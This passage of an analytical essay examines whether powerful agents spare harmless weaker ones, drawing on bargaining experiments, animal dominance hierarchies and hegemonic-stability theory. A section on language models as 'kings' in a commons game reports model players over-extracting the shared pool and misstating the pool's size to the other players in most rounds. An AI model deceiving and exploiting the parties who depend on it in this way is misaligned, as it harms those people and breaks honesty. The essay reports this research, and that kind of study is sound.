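Self-interested and prosocial students made nearly the same offers in the ordinary ultimatum game, where the responder had a full veto. When the veto was weak, the self-interested students cut their offers by 14 chips, even though they expected the responder to be less satisfied and more likely to reject. The small drop among prosocial students could be due to chance. An observer who saw only the ordinary game could not have told the two groups apart. Similarly, a powerful party's good behaviour toward people who can retaliate is poor evidence of how it would treat them if they could not.

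### The powerlessness effect

Van Dijk and colleagues stopped at a delta of 0.9 because they thought a recipient with no say would hardly be playing a game. Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues (2008) tested that case in *Less power or powerless?*, using a modified ultimatum game in which they varied the recipient's power. As in the earlier experiments, offers fell as power shifted toward the person dividing the money, but they rose again when recipients had no power at all.

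Handgraaf and colleagues trace the rise to a change in how the powerful player sees the situation. The proposer treats a recipient with a weak veto as an opponent in a negotiation and considers how much that opponent can do, but feels socially responsible toward a recipient with no power. In their statistical analysis, this change in framing accounted for the rise in offers. An earlier experiment by van Dijk and Vermunt also supports this explanation. *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* reports that dictators felt more strongly than ultimatum proposers that they ought to share the money fairly.

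The recipients did not predict this. They preferred more power to less and expected it to bring them more money, and this preference was strongest when the alternative was no power at all. Handgraaf and colleagues call this an empathy gap, meaning that people in one position misjudge how the situation looks from the other. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a weak party might keep a small amount of leverage that makes its treatment worse. A moderately dangerous group also fared worst in the earlier example of an elite choosing between repression and concessions, but that was because the elite feared it. Here, the recipient with a weak veto does badly because the stronger party responds to the veto by bargaining hard.

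The powerlessness effect and the older finding that dictators give less than ultimatum proposers can both be true. For example, offers might be 45 percent when the recipient has a full veto, 20 percent when the veto is very weak and 30 percent when there is none. The findings would contradict each other only if dictators gave less than proposers who face a very weak veto. Dictators do usually give about 30 percent, which is below the average of 38.7 chips that van Dijk and colleagues found when rejection destroyed a tenth of the money. But that comparison mixes experiments with different instructions, people and stakes, so it is much weaker evidence than a single experiment that varies only the recipient's power.

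### Does generosity return?

Power could change how people bargain without changing how much they care about others. *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game* (Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing, 2014) tested this by having Swiss students bargain over work. Each pair had to divide 300 simple additions, and a rejected offer raised the total to 600. In the "weak responder" version, a rejection always gave the responder 60 more additions and the proposer 240 more. In the "weak proposer" version, it saved the responder 30 additions and gave the proposer 330 more. A third version balanced the two players' power.

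Across 98 completed games, proposers offered to do less of the work when the responder was weak than when power was balanced. They also offered less when they themselves were weak, perhaps because they expected the responder to reject any offer. At the end, players could donate part of their 17-franc fee to the Red Cross. About a third did, and power had no clear effect on how much they gave. Ciampaglia and colleagues conclude that power may change how people bargain without changing their concern for others. However, the donations went to the Red Cross rather than the other player, and even a weak responder could still make the proposer do 240 sums, so this experiment could not show the effect of complete powerlessness.

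A more recent experiment did include powerless recipients. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, put 256 students in Finland into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, one proposer divided 100 points and had to give at least 10 to each of the three responders. The responders could then secretly spend up to 10 points each on a joint attempt to wipe out the proposer's share. Their total spending set the chance of success, up to 95 percent. Responders lost the points they spent and kept the rest whether or not the attempt worked, so each had an incentive to leave the spending to the others.

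Gordon and Puurtinen varied how hard it was for three responders to resist. In the Easy condition, one determined responder could make success likely. In the Hard condition, all three had to spend nearly everything. In the Impossible condition, they could do nothing to resist.

| Resistance | Average points offered to the three responders | Points per responder |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.8 | 21.9 |
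| Medium | 62.6 | 20.9 |
| Hard | 52.4 | 17.5 |
| Impossible | 51.2 | 17.1 |

An equal split among all four players would have given the responders 75 points. Offers were slightly lower when resistance was impossible than in the Hard condition. Each of these two conditions had only 16 groups, and offers varied widely, so the experiment could have missed a renewed rise of several points.

Proposers reacted to the possibility of resistance before anyone had resisted. In the second round, when nobody yet knew that responders could resist, offers did not clearly differ between conditions. In the third round, Gordon and Puurtinen explained the rules for resistance, and the average offer in the Easy condition rose from 56 to 67 points. In the Impossible condition, it was 49. Actual rejections had no clear effect on later offers.

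The proposers' views of fairness also fit badly with the idea that powerlessness evokes responsibility. Proposers who faced easy resistance were more likely to say it was their job to ensure fairness than those who faced hard resistance. Gordon and Puurtinen left the Impossible groups out of that comparison, so proposers in those groups may still have felt a stronger sense of duty. When asked how many of the 100 points it was fair to keep, proposers answered 45 on average in the Impossible condition and 30 in the Easy one. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it suggests that unchecked proposers may have adjusted their idea of fairness to suit themselves.

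Two differences between the experiments could explain why only one found the effect. Handgraaf and colleagues' players dealt with one recipient, while Gordon and Puurtinen's dealt with three, and people tend to behave more selfishly toward larger groups. It may be easier to feel responsible for one helpless person than for several. The required minimum of 10 points per recipient may also have reassured proposers that nobody would leave with nothing.

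### Giving up control

Some people choose to let a weaker party veto their decisions. In *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, Shor (2009) let proposers decide whether the recipient could reject their division of $10. In an online group, 33 of 54 people granted the veto, as did 26 of 52 students. Someone who wanted as much money as possible, or who had a particular fair split in mind, would have kept full control.

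Having to decide openly whether to hold absolute power also seems to have made those who kept it more generous. They most often split the money equally, whereas ordinary dictators in the same study gave an average of $2.87 in the online sample and $2.66 in the student sample, and more than 30 percent of them gave nothing.

In another version, proposers could keep the whole $10, and Shor would then never recruit a recipient. A significant share still chose to play the ultimatum game, which gives the recipient a veto, even though nobody else would have known if they had refused. This is some of the better evidence that people will share power without being forced to. But proposers who already plan to divide the money equally risk almost nothing by accepting a veto. Recipients mainly need protection from proposers who plan to keep most of the money, and those proposers have the strongest reason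 to refuse a veto.

### When dictators can also take

In the standard dictator game, the dictator can only give, so the recipient cannot end up worse off. Outside the laboratory, a strong party can usually take as well. John List tested how the option to take affects giving in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007). Both players received $5, and the dictator got another $5 to divide. About 71 percent of dictators gave something. When they could also take $1 from the recipient, about 35 percent gave. When they could take all of the recipient's $5, about 10 percent gave and most took money.

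People probably give less when they can also take because they want to avoid the meanest option. A small gift looks decent when the meanest option is to give nothing, but when it is to take $5, simply not taking anything looks decent. The change would be hard to explain if generosity came only from a steady concern for the other person, because someone who would rather give $1 than nothing should not switch to giving nothing, or to taking, just because taking has become possible. Nicholas Bardsley's *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?* (2008) also found that people gave less once they could take.

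List also found that when both players had first worked for their money, about two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took. The recipients could not defend their earnings, but most kept them, apparently because the dictators respected the work behind them. Hume expected people to treat powerless creatures gently but not to respect their property, whereas these dictators respected the recipients' property but gave them nothing extra.

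The powerlessness effect is about how much people give. The sense of responsibility behind it might also stop them from taking, but experiments without an option to take cannot show that. In Caldara and colleagues' experiment, most people took from a harmless partner when they could keep the money.

### Bosses and kings

A strong player may also hold back to protect a shared resource. The economists James Cox and James Walker and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied this in *Bosses and Kings* (2011). Four people share a pool of $120, and each can take up to $30. A player receives $1 for every $3 they take, and at the end the four split whatever is left equally. Taking $3 therefore earns the taker $1 but reduces their share by 75 cents, for a net gain of 25 cents, and it costs each of the other three 75 cents.

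In the basic game, all four players choose at the same time. In the boss game, three workers choose first, and the boss then sees what they took and can take up to $30 as well. In the king game, three "peasants" choose first, and the king can then take everything that remains. If nobody takes anything, each player earns $30. If the peasants take nothing and the king empties the pool, the king earns $40 and they earn nothing, so the king gains $10 and the peasants lose a total of $90.

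Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, reports that the 19 human kings in this game took an average of $18.16. Borah's figures imply that about $70 was left in the pool when the king moved, so the average king took roughly a quarter of it. Some kings may have taken nothing and others everything, but as a group they took much less than they could have.

Cox, Ostrom and Walker also ran a version with the same possible payoffs, but players started with their own money and chose how much to put into the pool. Kings took only 63 cents on average in this version, according to Borah. People seem much less willing to take what someone else has contributed than to take from a common stock, which fits List's finding about earned money. A weak party may therefore be safer if the strong see what it has as its own property. An unclaimed forest or fishery would have less protection, even if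 people depend on it to live.

### Language models as kings

The human groups played only once, so the king had no future income to protect. Borah turned the game into a 12-round simulation played by four copies of the same large language model. Whatever remains in the pool after each round doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses for good if less than $12 remains. Together, the four copies can take half of a full pool every round without shrinking it. Borah ran each version five times with each model. Results for six of the eleven models are below.

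| Model | Pools that lasted 12 rounds under a boss | Pools that lasted 12 rounds under a king | Average rounds survived under a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 3.8 |
| o3 | 40% | 40% | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 0% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% | 1.2 |

Each percentage in the table comes from only five runs, so 40 percent is two pools and small differences mean little. GPT-5's drop from five successes to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

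A selfish king who planned ahead would have left enough in the pool for it to refill. Suppose the peasants take $9 each per round, leaving $93. A king who takes $33 leaves $60, which doubles back to $120. He earns $11 from the money taken plus $15 from a quarter of what remains, or $26 a round. A king who takes all $93 earns $31 once and nothing afterwards. If the first king empties the pool only in the last of 12 rounds, he earns $317 in total, about ten times as much as the second. In the GPT-5 groups, average earnings per player fell from $235 under a boss to $46 under a king. Earnings within each group were fairly equal, so the king lost heavily too.

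The cap, not the boss's restraint, protected the GPT-5 workers. The boss took the maximum of about $30 in every round while the workers took about $9 each, for a total of $57, just under the $60 the pool could replace. Without the cap, the same model's king took a little less in the first round, about $26. But the peasants took about $16 each, judging by the amount Borah reports they left, which brought the total to about $73.

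Borah attributes the collapses mainly to the dominant player, and across all eleven models, pools did collapse sooner when that player took a larger share. But for GPT-5, the first-round figures suggest that the peasants' reaction to an unchecked king caused much of the collapse. In their written reasoning, GPT-5 peasants often concluded that cooperation was futile when nothing limited the king. They couldn't act against the king directly, but they could take money before the king did, as in the first-strike games. The cap seems to have helped by making it safe for them to leave money in the pool.

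The GPT-4o king kept the pool from collapsing, but there is little evidence that it cared about the peasants. It took about $15 a round until the last round, when it took about $75. Its reasoning in that round included, "This is the final month, so there is no need to consider sustainability". Olson's stationary bandit would behave the same way if he learned that he would lose power the next day. In the last round the peasants also wrote about maximising their own earnings, but across these runs they almost never took more than an equal share of what the pool could replace.

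Outcomes were worse when the king also controlled information. In a fourth version, only the king knew the true size of the pool, and the king announced a figure before the peasants chose. The kings from the six models in the table announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated the pool, which would lead the peasants to take less and leave more for the king. GPT-4o kings lied in every round, and the share of GPT-4o pools that lasted fell from 100 to 60 percent.

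The word "king" does not explain these results. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters, GPT-4o still kept every pool alive and GPT-4o mini still destroyed every one. More capable models were not reliably more restrained either. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o but did much worse under a king, while Gemini 3.1 Flash, newer still, kept all its pools alive and had the most restrained king of the eleven. Bad arithmetic was not the main cause of the failures. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly, yet its kings took most of the pool in the first round.

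### Language models as dictators

Language models appear far more generous than people in the dictator game, where people give away about 28 percent on average. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to divide money or goods with another participant, using ten differently worded requests, each repeated ten times. Most models usually split the amount equally, and some, including Grok, Gemini and Llama models, often gave away more than half. Only the Qwen model leaned toward keeping more.

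Small changes in wording had large effects on some models. The Gemini model was far more generous when the request used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". Einwiller and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a user's request. Long prompts taken from DeepSeek's and Grok's products made several other companies' models more generous. The DeepSeek and Claude models hardly changed their answers across the variations.

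An equal split is also the obvious, respectable answer to a question about sharing, and training may have taught the models to give it. The models had no use for the money, so they gave up nothing of value by being generous. The instructions in Borah's game spelled out a payoff for each player, and the game had no familiar answer. Most of the eight dictators were also small models, and companies have since released much more capable ones.

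Einwiller and colleagues did not let the models take money from the other participant or let recipients reject the split. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether the models would have offered more to recipients who could reject it, or whether any model would have left a powerless recipient's own money alone.

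## How dominant animals treat harmless ones

Animals compete for food, territory and mates that they need, whereas people in laboratory studies usually play for small sums and may behave well because a researcher is watching. Biologists call an animal dominant over another, the subordinate, if it usually wins their contests. In several species, dominant animals tolerate subordinates that are clearly no danger to them, but in others they drive out or kill animals that could hardly hurt them.

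### Dull young buntings

The lazuli bunting is a small songbird of western North America. Adult males are bright blue, but yearling males range from very dull to bright. *Disruptive sexual selection for plumage coloration in a passerine bird* (Greene et al., 2000) found that the dullest and brightest yearlings got better territories and had more mates and offspring than those in between. Adult males were less aggressive toward dull yearlings than toward brighter ones, and let the dull ones settle on good land nearby.

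The adults gained from this too. According to Science News' *Dull birds and bright ones beat so-so guys*, paternity tests showed that other males, possibly including the tolerant neighbour, mated with the dull yearlings' partners. A dull yearling still fathered more chicks than a moderately blue one. A dull neighbour is therefore both a weak rival and a useful one, and the study cannot show which of these explains the adult's tolerance.

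The moderately blue yearlings did worst, much like the moderately dangerous poor in the earlier example of repression. Adults were also hostile to bright blue yearlings, but those birds did well anyway, presumably because they could defend a territory.

Dull colours do not always protect a bird from attack. *Despotic aggression in pre-moulting painted buntings*, on a close relative of the lazuli bunting, reports that adult males started most of the fights in late July, shortly before their moult. They attacked green birds, most of them young males or adult females, as well as other adults.

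### Fish that stay small

Clownfish live in sea anemones in groups made up of a breeding pair and several smaller fish that do not breed. Leaving the anemone is risky, so the smaller fish wait to inherit a breeding place. According to *Elevated CO2 and food ration affect growth but not the size-based hierarchy*, each fish is about 10 percent shorter than the one ranked above it. The biologist Peter Buston reported in 2003 that subordinates maintain these size gaps by limiting their own growth.

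Female coral gobies also avoid challenging higher-ranked fish, in their case by eating less to stay smaller. Only the top male and top female breed, while the other females queue in order of size. Live Science's *Subordinate Fish Starve to Avoid Conflict* describes eviction from the group as probably fatal. Marian Wong and her colleagues found in 2007 that a female stops feeding when she comes within about 5 percent of the size of the fish above her. Evictions are uncommon in the wild, and in Reef Builders' *coral reef fish starve themselves to maintain social order* (2007), Wong attributes the peace more to the threat of punishment than to punishment itself.

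*The role of threats in animal cooperation* points out that low-ranking fish might also be small because the others eat most of the food. But *Fasting or feasting in a fish social hierarchy* reports that gobies cut their own food intake just as they approach the size that risks a fight, which a simple shortage would not explain.

Clownfish are some of the best animal evidence for the view that powerful agents are harsh because they feel threatened. A subordinate is safe while it is small, but the same fish is in danger once it is large enough to compete. To stay safe, it gives up growth and breeding, perhaps for years. The dominant fish does not have to care about the subordinate to tolerate it, and *No evidence for kin selection as an explanation for social group formation* (2025) found that kinship does not explain why breeding clownfish accept subordinates.

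Even among anemonefish, species differ in whether dominants leave much smaller subordinates alone. *Pay-to-stay drives the evolution of helping independent of kin selection* (2026) found that dominant orange clownfish punished only subordinates close to their own size. Dominants of the related *Amphiprion perideraion* punished subordinates of all sizes and tended to punish the larger ones less.

### Neighbours and strangers

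Many territorial animals are less aggressive toward their neighbours than toward strangers, which biologists call the dear-enemy effect. *The role of neighbours in territorial systems* (Temeles, 1994) reviewed the evidence for it. One explanation is that neighbours are less of a threat. A neighbour already has a territory, so it may want only a mating or a little food, while a stranger may want to take over the whole territory. The other explanation is that animals fight partly to find out how strong an opponent is, and neighbours already know each other's strength.

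The two explanations make different predictions when a familiar neighbour becomes more dangerous. Male skylarks show no dear-enemy effect early in the breeding season, when they are settling and finding mates. In the middle of the season they become less aggressive toward neighbours but not toward strangers, and they become aggressive toward neighbours again once the young are independent. Neighbours do not become less familiar over the summer, so familiarity alone cannot explain why the aggression returns. *Extra-Pair Mating and Evolution of Cooperative Neighbourhoods* suggests that males may be less aggressive in midseason because some of their neighbours' chicks could be their own.

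Striped mice show the reverse effect. Neighbouring males steal matings, and territory owners attack them more than they attack strangers, according to *The nasty neighbour in the striped mouse (Rhabdomys pumilio) steals paternity*. *Vocal Complexity Constrains the Dear Enemy Effect* (2026) concludes that most evidence favours the threat explanation. Familiarity may still matter in some species, and *Familiarity mediated by body size predicts intraspecific aggression in farming damselfishes* (2025) links it to aggression in reef fish.

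Skylarks' tolerance of their neighbours is good evidence that animals adjust their aggression to the threat they face. It is much weaker evidence about how animals treat powerless ones, because a neighbour with its own territory can usually defend it. The skylark is avoiding a risky fight as well as ignoring a small danger.

### When a dominant shares breeding

In some groups the dominant animal lets subordinates breed, and in others it keeps all the breeding for itself. Biologists call unequal breeding within a group reproductive skew. Sandra Vehrencamp, and later Hudson Kern Reeve and Francis Ratnieks, explained it with models in which the dominant lets the subordinate do some of the breeding in return for its cooperation.

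Suppose a dominant female can raise 4 young alone, or the group can raise 7 if a subordinate stays to help. The subordinate could raise 2 by leaving. If the two are unrelated, the dominant has to let her have 2 young to keep her, and ends up with 5 of her own, one more than she would raise alone. If the group could raise only 5, the dominant would end up with 3, and would do better to let the subordinate leave.

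A sister will stay for fewer young of her own. Full sisters share half their genes, so in these models each sister's young are worth half as much to the other as her own. If the subordinate leaves, she gets 2 young of her own plus half of her sister's 4, for a total of 4. If she stays and has only 1, she gets 1 plus half of her sister's 6, which is also 4.

| Subordinate | What she could get without the dominant's consent | Young the dominant concedes | Young the dominant keeps |
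|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, can leave | 2 young elsewhere | 2 | 5 |
| Sister, can leave | 2 young elsewhere | 1 | 6 |
| Unrelated, cannot leave but can fight | 40% chance of winning and raising 4 alone | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Unrelated, cannot leave or fight | nothing | 0 | 7 |

In the last row, the subordinate is completely harmless and useful, yet she gets no young. The dominant has no reason to attack her or to concede anything to her. The weakened tribe in the example of bargaining with settlers was in much the same position. Kinship also works against the subordinate, because a sister benefits from the dominant's success, so the dominant can keep her with fewer concessions.

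In other models, the subordinate controls her own breeding and the dominant's only power is to evict her. With the same numbers, an unrelated subordinate could have up to 3 young, because a fourth would leave the dominant worse off than she would be alone. This limit depends on how much the subordinate adds to the group's output. If she added nothing, the dominant would lose by letting her breed at all.

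A related model by Hare, Reeve and Blossey concerns food or other resources that one animal holds and another wants. Raihani and Bshary (2020) describe the model in a correction to *Punishment*. In their account, animals respect one another's possessions as long as owners retaliate against raiders, but once inequality between the animals passes a certain point, raiding takes over until the inequality falls again.

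### Mongooses and meerkats

Banded mongooses provide a test of the eviction models. Several females breed at once, and subordinates' litters reduce the dominants' breeding success. Dominants respond by driving out groups of subordinates. The threat of eviction restrains subordinate gobies, but *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)* found no evidence that it makes subordinate mongooses hold back from breeding.

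One probable reason is that a pregnant female who lost her litter after being driven out could usually return, so she had little to gain by holding back from breeding. Dominants also frequently evicted females who were not pregnant. They may have been unable to tell which females were pregnant, or may have gained nothing by distinguishing them, since a female who is not breeding now will very probably breed next time. Either way, subordinates could be evicted even if they had done nothing to provoke it.

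A dominant goby can easily see how big a subordinate is, and a subordinate that stays small remains a weak rival. A dominant mongoose has no such assurance about a subordinate that holds back this time. The goby evidence suggests that dominants can tolerate harmless subordinates, but the mongoose evidence suggests that they do so only when they can recognise the harmlessness and expect it to last.

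Dominant female meerkats evict subordinate females from the group, mostly when the dominant female is pregnant. Andrew Young and his colleagues reported in 2006 that the stress of eviction made subordinates less likely to conceive and more likely to lose their litters. A subordinate would lose a fight with the dominant female but can still harm her, because pregnant subordinates sometimes kill other females' pups.

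### Who gets attacked

If animals attack mainly to hold off challengers, they should direct most of their aggression at those just below them in rank. Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo (2018), in *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies*, looked for this pattern in records from 172 groups of 85 species. They ranked the animals, measured how far down the hierarchy each one directed its aggression, and compared the results with simulated groups in which animals attacked lower-ranked members at random.

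| Pattern | Main targets | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Downward heuristic | All lower-ranked animals about equally | 77% |
| Close competitors | Those just below the attacker | 13% |
| Bullying | Those far below the attacker | 9% |

One group fitted none of these patterns. In most groups, then, dominant animals did not attack the weakest members noticeably less than they attacked their closest rivals. The weakest may be worse off overall because more animals outrank them. Suppose each animal in a group of five, except the lowest, makes 12 attacks, spread evenly among those below it. The second-ranked animal suffers 3 attacks, the third 7, the fourth 13 and the lowest 25.

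The 77 percent figure includes every group whose behaviour the simple rule could have produced, so some of those groups may have had a weak preference for rivals or for the weakest. Most records show who won an encounter but not who started it, and they do not distinguish a threatening display from a serious wound. The pattern also varies within species. Of the 37 species with two or more classified groups, 46 percent had groups with different patterns. Yellow baboons split evenly, with five groups attacking lower-ranked animals in general and five targeting close competitors. *Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns* reports that a group's pattern can change when researchers alter its social conditions.

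Attacking animals that pose no challenge may help prevent challenges. The primatologist Joan Silk argued in 2002 that unprovoked and unpredictable aggression is an easy way for dominant primates to keep subordinates cowed. Subordinates cannot avoid such attacks by behaving well, and they stay nervous even when nothing is happening. The attacks carry little risk when the victim cannot hit back. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* similarly argues that punishment may evolve more easily in steep hierarchies where the punisher risks no retaliation.

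In Silk's account, the attacker is still protecting its rank, so its motive is related to threat, but being harmless doesn't help the victim. Eli Strauss, a behavioural ecologist who studies spotted hyenas in Kenya, calls the idea of dominant animals as benevolent leaders "wishful thinking" in the University of Cincinnati's *Unlocking the mysteries of the pecking order* (2022). He says dominant animals use their status to advance their own interests.

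### Chimpanzees that outnumber their victims

Chimpanzees provide the strongest evidence that being helpless does not protect an animal from stronger ones. Their communities defend territories, but members travel in parties whose size changes through the day, so a large party may come across a lone member of a neighbouring community. In 1991 Joseph Manson and Richard Wrangham proposed the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which holds that killing evolves where groups are hostile to one another and attackers can often find victims they can kill at little risk. Wrangham later wrote, in a passage quoted in the critical essay *Born to Live*, that seeing an opponent as vulnerable enough is necessary and sufficient for an attack on another community.

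Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, collected records from 18 chimpanzee communities over five decades. They counted 152 killings, of which researchers had observed 58, inferred 41 from strong evidence and suspected 53. Many victims were infants, and in the observed and inferred cases, 63 percent of victims belonged to another community, although chimpanzees meet outsiders far less often than members of their own community. In the 30 attacks on outsiders where both sides' numbers were known, attackers typically outnumbered defenders by eight to one.

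Some anthropologists blame killings among chimpanzees on human disturbance, such as feeding by researchers or deforestation. Wilson and colleagues found that killing rates rose with the number of males and the density of chimpanzees, but not with any of three measures of human impact. The highest rate was at Ngogo, a relatively undisturbed site in Uganda where nobody had fed the animals.

The Ngogo chimpanzees also show how killing neighbours can benefit the killers. Between 1998 and 2008 they killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, and in 2009 they expanded their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22 percent. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares the three years before the expansion with the three years after. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before the age of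 three fell from 41 to 8 percent. Fruit had not become more plentiful within the territory. This is a before-and-after comparison of one community, so something else may have contributed, but the differences are large.

A lone chimpanzee facing eight attackers is no immediate threat to them, but its death weakens a group that might raid them later. Wood and colleagues suggest that fewer raids by neighbours may be one reason more Ngogo infants survived. These killings could therefore be partly defensive, but they are still evidence against the simpler claim that attackers will be lenient toward an animal that cannot hurt them now.

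### What separates the cases

Breeding rivalry explains much of the difference. Gobies, lazuli buntings and meerkats are harshest toward animals that compete with them for mates or endanger their young. Chimpanzees sometimes took an infant and left its mother alive when they seemed able to kill her too. But animals also kill without breeding rivalry. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes two encounters in Gabon in which chimpanzees greatly outnumbered gorillas and killed an infant. The chimpanzees may have been hunting or competing for food.

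The risk of attacking also matters, and it is higher when the target has companions. Killing has always been rare among the chimpanzees of Taï in Ivory Coast, even when the population was larger. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* suggests that reliable food lets some populations travel in larger parties, which makes encounters more evenly matched. Bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relatives, also tend to stay together, and Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing in four bonobo communities. In these cases, a party's ability to defend its members may protect them better than harmlessness would.

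Bonobos usually tolerate outsiders, but low aggression between groups can exist alongside plenty of fighting within them. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (2026) found no overall difference in aggression between the two species within captive groups. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (2026) documents a deadly meeting between bonobo groups.

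Belonging to the same group gives animals some protection, but they can lose it if the group splits. The Ngogo chimpanzee community began to divide in 2015 and had become two separate groups by 2018. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of one group then made 24 attacks on the other, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Some of the victims had groomed and patrolled with their killers for years. The attackers came from the smaller group, which had 83 members to the other's 107, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). Their advantage came from having several attackers in the right place, not from belonging to the stronger community.

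Safety from outsiders may have helped cause the chimpanzee community's split. According to Sciency Thoughts' *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026), Sandel and colleagues suggest that the conquest of 2009 reduced the danger from neighbours and so loosened the bonds within the community. Scipio Nasica similarly feared what Rome would become without Carthage.

Personal ties can restrain animals from taking food as well as from killing. Lee Seung-gu (2026), in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, describes an experiment at a Ugandan sanctuary in which chimpanzees were less inclined to take food from close friends than from others. Kinship protects weaker animals less reliably than one might expect. Meerkats evict their own daughters and sisters, and clownfish tolerate subordinates that are unrelated to them.

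### From evolved behaviour to reasoning agents

Natural selection preserves behaviour that left more descendants in the past. A chimpanzee may simply tend to attack outsiders when its own party is much larger, without foreseeing that killing a neighbour may bring its community more fruit several years later. It would then attack even when the death brought no benefit. An agent that reasons about consequences could see that it had nothing to gain and leave the victim alone, but it could also find ways to profit from the weak that no chimpanzee would think of.

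Selection also favours animals that leave more descendants than others of their kind, so two members of a species can be rivals even if neither could injure the other. A harmless bird occupies a nest site, and its chicks will compete with its neighbour's. Reasoning agents need not want descendants or want to outdo anyone. Olson's ruler, for example, earns more when his subjects prosper. The rate at which animals kill the helpless is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent with other goals would do so.

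Silk made a similar point in a commentary on the chimpanzee killings, quoted in Arizona State University's *Study finds lethal aggression is natural in chimpanzees*. She wrote that the data show only that lethal aggression sometimes does chimpanzees more good than harm, and that this does not mean people are destined to be warlike. Generalizing from the gobies' restraint requires the same caution. A dominant goby may tolerate a small subordinate because chasing it away would waste energy, and a reasoning agent that could remove a harmless neighbour without effort or risk would not have that reason to leave it alone.

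## Dominant states and secure governments

Governments can plan further ahead than any animal, and a few have been far stronger than everyone around them. None has been as safe as the player with the only button in the preemptive strike game, but some have seen their most dangerous enemy disappear or had little to fear from their own subjects.

### What a hegemon provides and what it charges

Hegemonic-stability theory holds that the world economy is most open and stable when a single state dominates it. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, call it American political scientists' most prominent explanation of economic relations among the rich capitalist countries since 1945. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes a broader version, in which one state's dominance helps strong international regimes develop. A regime here means a set of shared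 rules, such as those for trade or exchange rates.

The economist Charles Kindleberger made the original argument in *The World in Depression* (1973). He thought the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country was steadying the world economy. Some country had to keep its market open to other countries' unsold goods, lend abroad when private lenders stopped, and supply cash in a banking panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but no longer had the money, and the United States had the money but refused.

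These services are public goods, so they benefit every country, whether or not it helps pay for them. Suppose that patrolling the world's sea lanes costs 30 a year and brings benefits of 100, divided in proportion to each country's share of trade. A state with 40 percent of the trade gains 40, so it will pay for the patrols by itself. The other states gain 60 and pay nothing. Weaker states do well under this arrangement even if the hegemon does not care about them.

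Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) describes a less generous dominant state, which provides security and protects property but makes the other states pay. Gilpin expected such a state to keep expanding until further expansion would cost as much as it brought in. In the example, a hegemon that charged the other states 50 for the patrols would still leave them 10 better off. If it could force them to pay 80, they would be 20 worse off than with no patrols. Olson's stationary bandit also provides order and charges for it, and his subjects have no guarantee of a fair price either.

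Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, called these two strands benevolent and coercive, and argued that both depend on doubtful assumptions. Both strands treat the issues as public goods, although a country can easily shut another out of its market. Both also assume that states cannot organise cooperation without a hegemon. But if two states each had 25 percent of the trade in the example, each would gain by paying 15, even though neither would pay 30 alone. Snidal concluded that a hegemon's decline could even leave the world better off.

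Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) added that cooperation can continue after the hegemon that started it loses its dominance. International rules help governments learn what others are doing and make new agreements easier to reach, so states have reason to maintain the rules. If weaker states can cooperate without a dominant state, they have less reason to accept its terms.

### Why a victor might bind itself

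In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry studied the postwar settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 to understand why the winner of a great war would limit its own power. A victor knows that its lead will shrink as other countries recover. It can take as much as possible while the lead lasts, or build institutions that restrain it now and still favour it later. Weaker states may agree to join because the institutions make it harder for the victor to dominate or abandon them.

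Suppose a victor could extract 10 a year from other states for 20 years, but only 4 a year for the next 20, for a total of 280. If it instead took 8 a year under rules that lasted all 40 years, it would collect 320. This victor holds back because it expects to grow weaker. One that expected to stay on top could take 10 every year and collect 400, so it would do better without the rules. Ikenberry also thinks that a hegemon spends less on enforcement if others regard its leadership as legitimate, which could give even a lasting hegemon a reason to show some restraint.

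The bargain works only if weaker states believe the dominant state will follow the rules. Ikenberry argues that America's open political system and its alliances made its promises believable after 1945. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, replies that this explanation rests on the kind of country the United States is and would not apply to every dominant state. The institutions also date from the start of the Cold War, when the United States had a powerful enemy and needed allies, so they are weak evidence that a state becomes more restrained once it is safe.

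### The United States without a rival

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States lost the only enemy that could match it. Scholars call a system with a single great power unipolarity. By 2011, the United States accounted for almost half of the world's military spending. If strong states mostly use force out of fear, the United States should have used less force after the Soviet collapse.

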